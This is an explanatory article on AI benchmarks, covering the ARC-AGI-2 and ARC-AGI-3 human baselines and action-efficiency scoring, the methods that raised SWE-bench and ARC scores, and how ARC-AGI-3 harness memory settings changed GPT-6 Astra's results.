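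For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. They paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, including grids from tasks the designers later dropped, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. A task remained eligible only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

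ARC Prize published two human scores at launch: 60% for the average panel member and 100% for "at least 2 humans". The second score counts a task as solved if at least two of the people who tried it succeeded. It had to be 100%, because ARC Prize had already dropped tasks that fewer than two people could solve. The average is the better comparison for a single system, and GPT-6.2's 95.8% is far above it.

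The technical paper gives the participants' average success rate as 66% across all attempts at test grids in the final set, or 75% when it groups the results by task. These figures probably understate what the participants could do, because the researchers counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who skipped a task after six seconds counted as having failed.

The human average on ARC-AGI-1 tasks was similar, at 64.2%, so by this measure ARC-AGI-2 tasks were only slightly harder for people. They took longer, though. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, while Chollet and colleagues give 2.7 minutes for the latter.

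Participants' occupation, programming skill and mathematical training had no clear effect on their results. This fits ARC's aim of testing reasoning without specialist knowledge, but participants described their own experience, which is a rough measure.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Chollet had already criticised the puzzle format in 2019. People usually solve real problems by trying something and seeing what happens, whereas an ARC puzzle provides all its evidence at the start. He suggested letting the solver request new test grids and get feedback on each answer until it could answer reliably. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which would more directly measure the efficiency in his definition of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 applies a similar idea to games.

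The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, actions may include five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. In official tests, the standing instruction to a model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and the rest covers only how to reply. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers received the same information.

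The designers want the games to test four abilities, which a maze with guards can illustrate:

- Exploration: the player presses each key to find out what it moves.
- Modelling: from a few turns, the player works out that a guard moves one cell whenever the player does.
- Goal-setting: nobody has told the player what to aim for, so the player has to guess, for instance, that an oddly coloured cell is the exit.
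- Planning and execution: the player finds a route that avoids the guard, and changes it if the guard does something unexpected.

An earlier list in *ARC Prize 2025* also included memory. The games require memory because each has at least six levels, and the later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it. In the game ls20, the chance is 1 in 355. For later levels, the designers required that a million random moves should not produce a win. To check that each game was new, they also looked for a single program that could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, they considered the games too similar.

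These checks make it unlikely that a system gets far by luck or by reusing one trick. However, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and lack the open-endedness of real situations.

### The action-efficiency formula

If h is the human baseline for a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game and a is the number of actions the system took to finish it, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

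An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions because otherwise a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit.

The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, as do ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow about 132%, because it applies the 1.15 limit before squaring.

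For a game with n levels, later levels count more: level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the system finishes the first k levels, the game score is the smaller of two numbers:

- the weighted average of the level scores, (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- the weighted share of levels finished, (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is a made-up game with five levels, to keep the arithmetic short.

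| Level (weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | (h/a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 (limit) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 43.1%. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, the system could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

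Only actions in the game count toward the score. A system can reason for an hour or run thousands of simulations between two moves without lowering its score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Human testers, by contrast, had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. The designers compare people and machines by actions alone, although they list data, time, computation and risk as resources that one might also count. In Chollet's terms, the number of actions roughly measures experience, but the score still doesn't account for priors.

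The foundation also stops a system when it has used five times the human baseline on a level, because long runs are expensive. It argues that this hardly affects the score, since a system that slow could earn at most 4% for the level. That is true of the level itself, but a system has to finish each level to reach the next, so the cut-off presumably also removes any chance of doing better on later levels, which have more weight.

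A system reaches the maximum level score of 115% by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Saving half the actions earns no more, so the score can't show how far a system surpasses people beyond that limit. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions as well. A system can also score 100% on a game without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a 100% score as matching or beating it on every level. In a five-level game, a system that scores 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to get 100% for the game, so it could use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on that level.

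Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to separate people from machines even after machines could finish the games. By September 2026 it had found that once frontier models understand a game, their efficiency is mostly within the human range. If this holds, such a model's score depends mainly on how many levels it finishes.

### How the baseline changed in April 2026

At the launch in March 2026, the baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and no level could score more than 100%. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player on each level, and the maximum level score rose to 115%.

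The foundation changed the baseline because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very fast baseline partly rewarded luck. It changed the limit because good levels could not make up for a bad one under the old limit, so a player who was much faster than the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100%.

Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and a system takes 30. The old baseline was 15, so the system would have scored (15/30)², or 25%. The new baseline is 20, so it scores (20/30)², or 44%. With an even number of finishers, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two, such as the third-fastest of four. When only two or three people finished a level, the second-fastest is the baseline under both rules, so the baseline for those levels did not change.

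ARC Prize says this changed published scores by about half a percentage point. That is too little to explain any of the later jumps to 30% and beyond. The revised paper puts the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%, slightly above the two figures the foundation gave in March. The foundation also updated 15 of the 25 public games on the same day, so older scores on the public set may not be strictly comparable with newer ones.

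### What "humans solve 100%" means

The human score on ARC-AGI-3 is 100% because the designers included only games that people had finished in testing, as with the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. According to the technical paper, about ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try. The foundation tested 414 candidates on 486 people (458 according to its web page), and the final benchmark has 135 games.

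The foundation's table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who played the easiest game, r11l, finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80.

Using the foundation's gameplay logs, OpenAI estimated that human players would average 48% on the public games under the action-efficiency formula. This figure measures something different from the 42%, because the formula gives some credit to players who stop halfway and takes some away from players who finish slowly. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since it published the estimate while arguing that the official test understated its model's performance. Still, an average near 48% is plausible, given that more than half of the attempts ended before the last level.

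The baseline comes from the more successful players. On the last level of sp80, it can only be the result of the slower of the two people who reached that level. A system that matches the baseline throughout therefore does better than the average player. But the testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so some could probably have played more efficiently. The foundation also left out sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, which may have raised the human average.

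In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to produce a striking result. The criticism of the 100% is fair, since the selection rule guarantees it and a reader could easily mistake it for an average. But momom2 also called the score close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. Later results don't support that, because several systems have scored well away from both extremes. The baseline is also now the median finisher.

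The best models scored about half a percent in March 2026, so they would have been far behind people even if the human baseline were 48% instead of 100%. The choice of baseline matters more for scores in the middle of the scale. A system that scores 50% on the public games has done about as well as the average tester, although the official wording suggests that it is only halfway to human performance. The human average is probably below 48% on the semi-private games used for official scores, because the designers made those games harder for people as well.

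## Why models first scored poorly, and what raised the scores

Models first scored poorly partly because they were limited in what they could do during the test. On SWE-bench in 2023, a model had one attempt to write a fix and could not browse the code or run it. Later systems could do both, and their developers also trained the models for this kind of work.

### One reply and no tools

A whole codebase was far too long for a model to read at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore searched for files resembling the bug report using BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with a query, and put as many in the prompt as would fit. The model had to reply with a patch in a strict format that lists the lines to remove and add.

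Many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to understanding the bug. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search that selected files for the model found all the files that the reference patch changed in about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. When the limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, apparently because the extra code was a distraction. The patch format was also an obstacle, as the grading software could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

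When Jimenez and colleagues cut the right files down to the lines that the reference patch changed, plus 15 lines on either side, Claude 2's score rose only from 4.8% to 5.9%, so finding the fault was not its main difficulty. Finding the fault mattered more for a later model, Claude 3 Opus, which solved 3.8% of the problems with files found by search and 9.4% with the shortened files.

### What a command interface changed

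*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness, also called SWE-agent, that turns the model into an agent. At each step the model writes a short thought and a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the result. The model can search the code, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines, and use ordinary shell commands, for instance to run a program. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the harness rejects it and shows the model why. The harness also produces the final patch from the edited files, so the model no longer has to write one in the strict format.

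Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes. The model solved 2.7% with retrieved files and a single reply, 11.0% with a plain Linux shell, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. On the full benchmark, it solved 1.3% with retrieval and 12.5% with SWE-agent. Because the model was the same throughout, the gain came from the harness and the additional computation it allowed. On Lite, the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 with retrieval to $1.67 with SWE-agent.

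They also changed parts of SWE-agent one at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent, with GPT-4 Turbo | Score on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
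| Model sees all earlier output in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

Some of these differences are small. A drop of three percentage points on 300 tasks is only nine tasks, and repeated runs of the same agent often solved different tasks. The results for editing and for one-at-a-time search are more convincing. With one-at-a-time search, GPT-4 Turbo tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or room in its prompt, and it did worse than with no special search.

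A typical successful run began by reproducing the bug or searching for its source, then alternated between editing and running code. This gave the model a chance it lacked in 2023 to notice a mistake, but it still often failed to recover. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. About half of the unsolved Lite tasks ended with a repair that was wrong or too narrow, according to an automatic classification that agreed with the researchers' labels on 87% of a sample.

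It is less clear how much of the gain came from running code and how much from finding the relevant code. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5% of the full benchmark with SWE-agent, not much more than the 9.4% it solved in a single reply when the researchers gave it the relevant lines. For that model, much of the tools' benefit may have come from letting it find those lines itself.

### What training on checkable code added

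SWE-agent left the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it further. The model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. This method suits software well because tests can do the scoring.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) are public. Before this training, the model solved only 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formed commands. They kept the same SWE-agent-style tools throughout, so the gain can't have come from the harness.

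Researchers ran a model ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and kept the 6,548 runs whose patches passed the tests. Training the model to imitate these runs raised its score to 20.5%.

Then came reinforcement learning. The model made ten attempts at each task and got a reward of 1 for passing the tests or 0 for failing, with a deduction for very long attempts. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

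advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose three of ten attempts pass and no deductions apply. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.7. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero, so the method drops the task.

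This raised the score to 35.7%. A second stage, with a longer context and twice as many steps, raised it to 39.0%, though the longer context and extra steps may themselves account for part of that increase. Before any training, the model solved only 31.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, fewer than the trained model solved in a single attempt. The model also improved on two sets of tasks that Golubev and colleagues had kept out of training, from about 15% to 35.0% on one and 31.7% on the other, so it had learned more than the answers to its training tasks, although the new tasks were of the same type.

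OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its larger models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. It attributes o1's gain to more computing power for reinforcement learning and says that o3 was trained with far more computation than o1. This comparison is less informative than Golubev and colleagues' experiment because OpenAI may have changed other things between models.

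By 2026, much smaller models could score well. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, with a harness that had only two tools. Its score on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Even before this training, it scored higher than Golubev and colleagues' trained model, which was 18 times as large. The harnesses differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the starting models had also improved.

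However, Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks from three public collections and found that the tests in nearly a third of them gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. Training on a carefully selected set of tasks raised the small model's score further, to 65.0%. Pass-or-fail rewards also don't reflect how a model reached its answer. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models compare their own attempts that had the same test result, and gave a small bonus for better debugging. This consistently improved scores on SWE-bench Verified.

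As models improved, they could score well with simpler harnesses. The team behind SWE-agent later wrote mini-SWE-agent, whose central program is about 100 lines long and gives the model only a shell. The project's page, *mini swe agent*, claims a score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell. The two task sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the later progress came from the models.

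### Three explanations for the early ARC scores

Early ARC scores were low even though ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles include all the evidence and have no codebase to search. In March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answered without long reasoning, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations.

**Models did not adapt to each puzzle.** A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. If it also answers without working through the problem, it relies largely on patterns from its training, but each ARC puzzle has a new rule. Systems that adapt score much higher. *arc tiny transformer models* describes a network with 50 million weights that solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks directly and 47.75% after further training at test time. For the higher score, it also generated 128 candidate answers from altered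 versions of each puzzle and had two guesses, so the gain can't all be attributed to adaptation.

Language models have trouble reading ARC grids because they usually receive them as rows of numbers. In a grid 30 cells wide, the cell directly below another comes 30 places later in the text, so the model has to work out which cells touch.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small network trained only on grid puzzles, gives evidence that how a network represents the grid matters. The network's score on the public evaluation set fell from 44% to 24% when the author replaced a three-dimensional code for each cell's position with a one-dimensional one. The score also fell to 24% when the author removed a learned label identifying each puzzle, so in this network the position code and the label mattered about equally.

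That result may not carry over to large language models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 when the grids were written as lists of numbers, so that format doesn't stop a capable model from solving the puzzles. ARC Prize examined ARC-AGI-2 tasks that no leading reasoning system had solved by March 2025. The systems detected symmetry and connected shapes but missed that some shapes stood for something else. They applied single rules consistently but struggled when several rules interacted. These failures look more like problems of reasoning than of reading, although ARC Prize chose the tasks because every system had failed on them.

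**Large grids leave more room for error.** An ARC answer counts only if every cell is right. If a model knows the rule and has a 99.9% chance of writing each cell correctly, independently of the others, it would get a 5 by 5 grid right about 98% of the time (0.999²⁵) but a 30 by 30 grid only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). Real errors are not independent, and this calculation doesn't measure how often models failed in this way, but it shows that a low score could include puzzles whose rule the model had understood. A short program that carries out the rule avoids this problem, since it can fill a large grid as reliably as a small one.

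### Searching for programs and training on the puzzle

The table compares some of the systems that raised ARC scores. "Cost" is the reported cost per task unless otherwise noted, and for most systems it excludes earlier training.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, direct answer | 10.3% | 0% | $0.29 | Semi-private |
| o3-mini-high, longer reasoning | 35% | 0% | $0.41 | Semi-private |
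| o3 preview, low-compute run | 75.7% | About 4% (estimate) | $200 | Semi-private |
| ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 | Private |
| NVARC, test-time training | – | 24.0% | $0.20 | Private |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| Poetiq's loop on Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |
| Small network from the 67-cent post | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for the whole run | Public evaluation |

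A language model can make better guesses than the brute-force programs of 2020. It writes possible programs for a puzzle, and a computer runs each one on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, used this kind of search to reach 43% on ARC-AGI-Pub, ARC Prize's ranking for systems outside the competition's computing limits. Jeremy Berman then took first place with Claude Sonnet 3.5. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his method, which kept promising programs and had the model write new versions of them. Both men used unmodified commercial models, and their gains came mainly from computation and search methods built for ARC.

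Test-time training changes a model's weights for the puzzles it is about to attempt. A system might take a puzzle's three example pairs, make rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, and train the model briefly on them. It then answers several versions of the test grid, undoes the changes in each answer, and picks the most consistent answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) reported 53% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set with an eight-billion-weight language model.

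The ARChitects, a competition team, scored about the same on the private set with a related method, but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24% by building on the ARChitects' system and adding many artificially generated puzzles. Its score therefore reflects both adaptation at test time and heavy preparation for ARC.

The low cost per task leaves out some of that preparation. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) worked with a network whose full training takes about 750,000 steps, while the competition's time limit allowed about 15,000 smaller steps. McGovern therefore trained the network on public puzzles in advance, since the rules don't limit earlier computation, and only fine-tuned it during the competition.

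### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's o3 adapted differently, by reasoning at length before it answered. Training for such reasoning seems to help even without an enormous budget. Among the smaller models in the table, the reasoning model o3-mini-high scored more than three times as high as GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-1 and cost only 12 cents more per task.

Computation was also important to o3's score. Its low-compute run cost about $200 per task, compared with $17 for the human panel, and a run with much more compute scored only 11.8 percentage points higher. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on part of the public ARC training set. The set is meant for that purpose, but the result is not a pure measure of general reasoning.

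The improvement didn't carry over to ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize estimated the same system's score at about 4%. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* takes such drops as evidence that models had learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. This conclusion is too strong because ARC-AGI-2 was also harder, so a model with some general reasoning ability could have done badly on it.

### One refinement loop, step by step

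A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to improve the next proposal. ARC Prize named this the main theme of its 2025 competition. The earlier puzzle, in which a red cell moves until it touches a blue one, can illustrate how a loop works:

1. The system shows a language model the two examples and asks for a program that turns each input grid into its output.
2. The model writes a program that moves the red cell three places to the right.
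3. The system runs it on both examples. The first output is correct, but in the second, red should have moved up two cells.
4. The system sends the model the program and a description of the error.
5. The model writes a new program: find the blue cell, and move red towards it along their shared row or column until they touch.
6. This program reproduces both examples, so the system runs it on the test grid. Red moves left and stops beside blue, which is the correct answer.

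A rule can pass the check and still be wrong. The model could have written "move right if blue is in the same row and up if it is in the same column, until the cells touch". This works for both examples but fails on the test, where red has to move left. Systems can reduce this risk by collecting several programs that fit the examples and comparing their answers.

The loop depends on the model having something to check its attempts against. An ARC puzzle includes solved examples, and a SWE-bench agent can write a short script that reproduces the bug. An ARC-AGI-3 game begins with no solved examples, which may have contributed to models' very low scores on it in early 2026.

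Some refinement loops use instructions in ordinary language instead of code. Berman's 2025 system evolved these instructions from one round to the next. Another entrant, Eric Pang, used Python and saved useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. Test-time training refines the network's weights instead of a written program, and *ARC Prize 2025* counts it as refinement too.

Poetiq's loop, a harness of this type, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% but made each task about 38 times as expensive. The underlying model didn't change, so the gain came from extra computation and a method built for this kind of puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. ARC Prize found that such loops still needed a model with enough knowledge of the subject, and that the ones it had seen were specific to one type of task.

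Commercial models already do something similar within their reasoning. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a constraint of the puzzle that its solution broke, then searched for another arrangement. The amount of reasoning can vary widely. On the same ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize expected companies to build refinement loops into their own systems. Such built-in loops may help explain how GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 without a named outside harness. Better training and more computation probably also contributed, and ARC puzzles in the training data may have too, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each mattered.

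### Small networks that only solve grids

Some surprising ARC results came from networks far smaller than any commercial language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a rough answer and numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. The 67-cent post objects that the seven million figure excludes more than 100 million weights in the table that represents individual puzzles.

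CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and gets no training before it is given a puzzle. It searches for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the idea that a short description is likely to capture the rule. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on one consumer graphics card.

Researchers disagree about why these networks work. In ARC Prize's tests, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a forerunner of the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The model's developers had emphasised its two-level design, but ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that a standard network of similar size did nearly as well, and that repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training.

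Even the loop may not be essential. The network in the 67-cent post has none, yet it nearly matched the Tiny Recursive Model on the public tasks after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It did benefit from training on many puzzles together, since its score fell to 20% when it was trained on each puzzle separately.

These networks' scores come from methods designed for ARC, not from general ability. They process only grids, so they can't read a bug report or hold a conversation. Yet the 67-cent network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, which is far above the 10.3% scored by GPT-4.5, a model that can write code and answer questions on thousands of subjects. The gap is large even allowing for the network's easier set of tasks.

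## How much of a score comes from the software around the model

SWE-agent and Poetiq's loop raised scores by giving a model more ways to work. A harness can also lower a score by restricting what the model can use. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case, because OpenAI and ARC Prize each tested a model with and without access to its own earlier reasoning.

### Why models failed in spring 2026

In an analysis published on 1 May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

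Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which one dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, in which a bouncing ball knocks out bricks, and also scored 0%.

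Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite that mistake. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking targets and never recovered.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, it identified that an object's movement was mirrored, then went back to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

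The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct. The model did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation analysed separate runs with a setup that prompted fuller explanations. Those runs may not show exactly why the model failed in the official test.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI examined its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, and traced much of the model's confusion to the official harness.

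The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but it had to work out the game afresh on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at once. On a level that took 60 moves, it would have lost the opening moves before it finished.

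OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One retained the private reasoning. The other, compaction, summarised a conversation that grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of one game. According to OpenAI, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

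OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on only 25 games. However, the model and the games stayed the same, and ARC Prize later measured an even larger gain with another model.

Given OpenAI's result, the harness may have caused some of the failures that looked like poor reasoning in the spring analysis. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered, as one would expect if it no longer had access to its reasoning for those answers. But the harness probably didn't cause all of the failures, since even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

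### What a model keeps after each move

ARC Prize now has two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, a turn works like this:

1. The harness sends the model a short standing instruction, the conversation so far, and the current grid as text.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that contains an action and any notes it wants to keep.
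3. The harness finds the action in the reply and passes it to the game. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model can name the action in ordinary text or in a structured format, and the harness tries again if a structured reply is invalid.
4. The game returns the new grid, or several grids if something moves across the screen.
5. The harness adds the reply and the new grid to the conversation and discards the private reasoning.

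Suppose on turn 5 a model works out that a guard moves whenever the player does, but replies only "left". On turn 6 it can see what happened, but it has to infer the guard's rule again. If it had replied "The guard moves when I move. Left", it could have read the rule on turn 6. It would also have to repeat the note from time to time if the harness drops old messages, as OpenAI found in July.

According to the launch version of the standing instruction, printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The instruction omits the fact that private reasoning will not carry over, so a model has to infer that it should write its conclusions in the reply.

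The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. After each move, it also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and makes it available for the next request. When the conversation gets too long, the developer's compaction feature condenses it. On turn 6, the model would still have its conclusion about the guard, whether or not it had written a note.

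### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: run cost | Provider Adapter: run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
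| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. The Next Web pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The effort setting changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the adapter, where every score was close to the maximum.

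Astra's two lowest Standard scores were with no reasoning effort and with low effort, and the score with no effort was twice as high. Chance may explain part of this 17.7-point gap, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score. But if each of the 55 games were simply won or lost, and the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so chance alone would not usually produce a gap this large.

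The harness is another possible explanation. With reasoning off, a model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do some of that thinking privately and then lose it. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not explain all of the adapter's gains. With effort set to "none", the model should have little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably comes from compaction or some other difference in how the harnesses handle old messages.

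In the adapter, the cost of a run rose steadily as effort fell, and in the Standard harness the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six. This is probably because a model that plays badly takes more turns and has to process the conversation again on each one. On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Over all the runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast.

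Even the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline represents a typical successful player playing the game for the first time.

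In the Standard harness, a good score depends partly on good notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. One began "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Others listed the coordinates of each control or the order in which to extend and retract parts of a mechanism. Astra still scored 36 points lower with such notes than with the adapter at the same effort, so the notes did not make up for the memory that the adapter preserved.

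### Why 99.9% does not compare with 7.8%

After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison in its launch coverage, later explained that it was flawed because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score and is the improvement that the official tests support.

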